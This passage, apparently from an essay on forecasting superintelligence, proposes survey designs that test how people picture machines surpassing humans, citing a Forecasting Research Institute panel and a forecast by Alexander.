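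None of these tests covers how much better the machine is, which distinguishes a superintelligence from a very good colleague. Researchers could describe a machine to one group as equal to the best human mathematician, to a second as slightly better and to a third as far better. Each group would then estimate how many of a hundred famous open problems the machine would solve in a year. Mathematics suits this test because a proof needs no factories or drug trials. If all three groups gave similar answers, that would suggest people had read "far better" without giving it any meaning.

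Asking people about concrete consequences could show what they picture without supplying a story for them. Respondents might describe a school or a hospital ten years after machines have surpassed people at everything, including who makes the decisions and what the staff do. The Forecasting Research Institute took a step in this direction in the spring of 2026, when it asked its LEAP panel how AI would affect people's ability to solve problems, make difficult decisions, form relationships and think creatively. Because these questions concern AI's effects on people, the answers are weaker evidence of how panellists imagine the machine itself.

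Surveys could also split "superintelligence" into separate claims about whether machines will beat the best human in a named field, by how much, and at what cost, and whether employers will then use them. Alexander, for example, gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge work, and separately forecasts the delay before people use it. A reader who disagrees with him can say which forecast they dispute. They couldn't do that with a single date for "machines better at everything".
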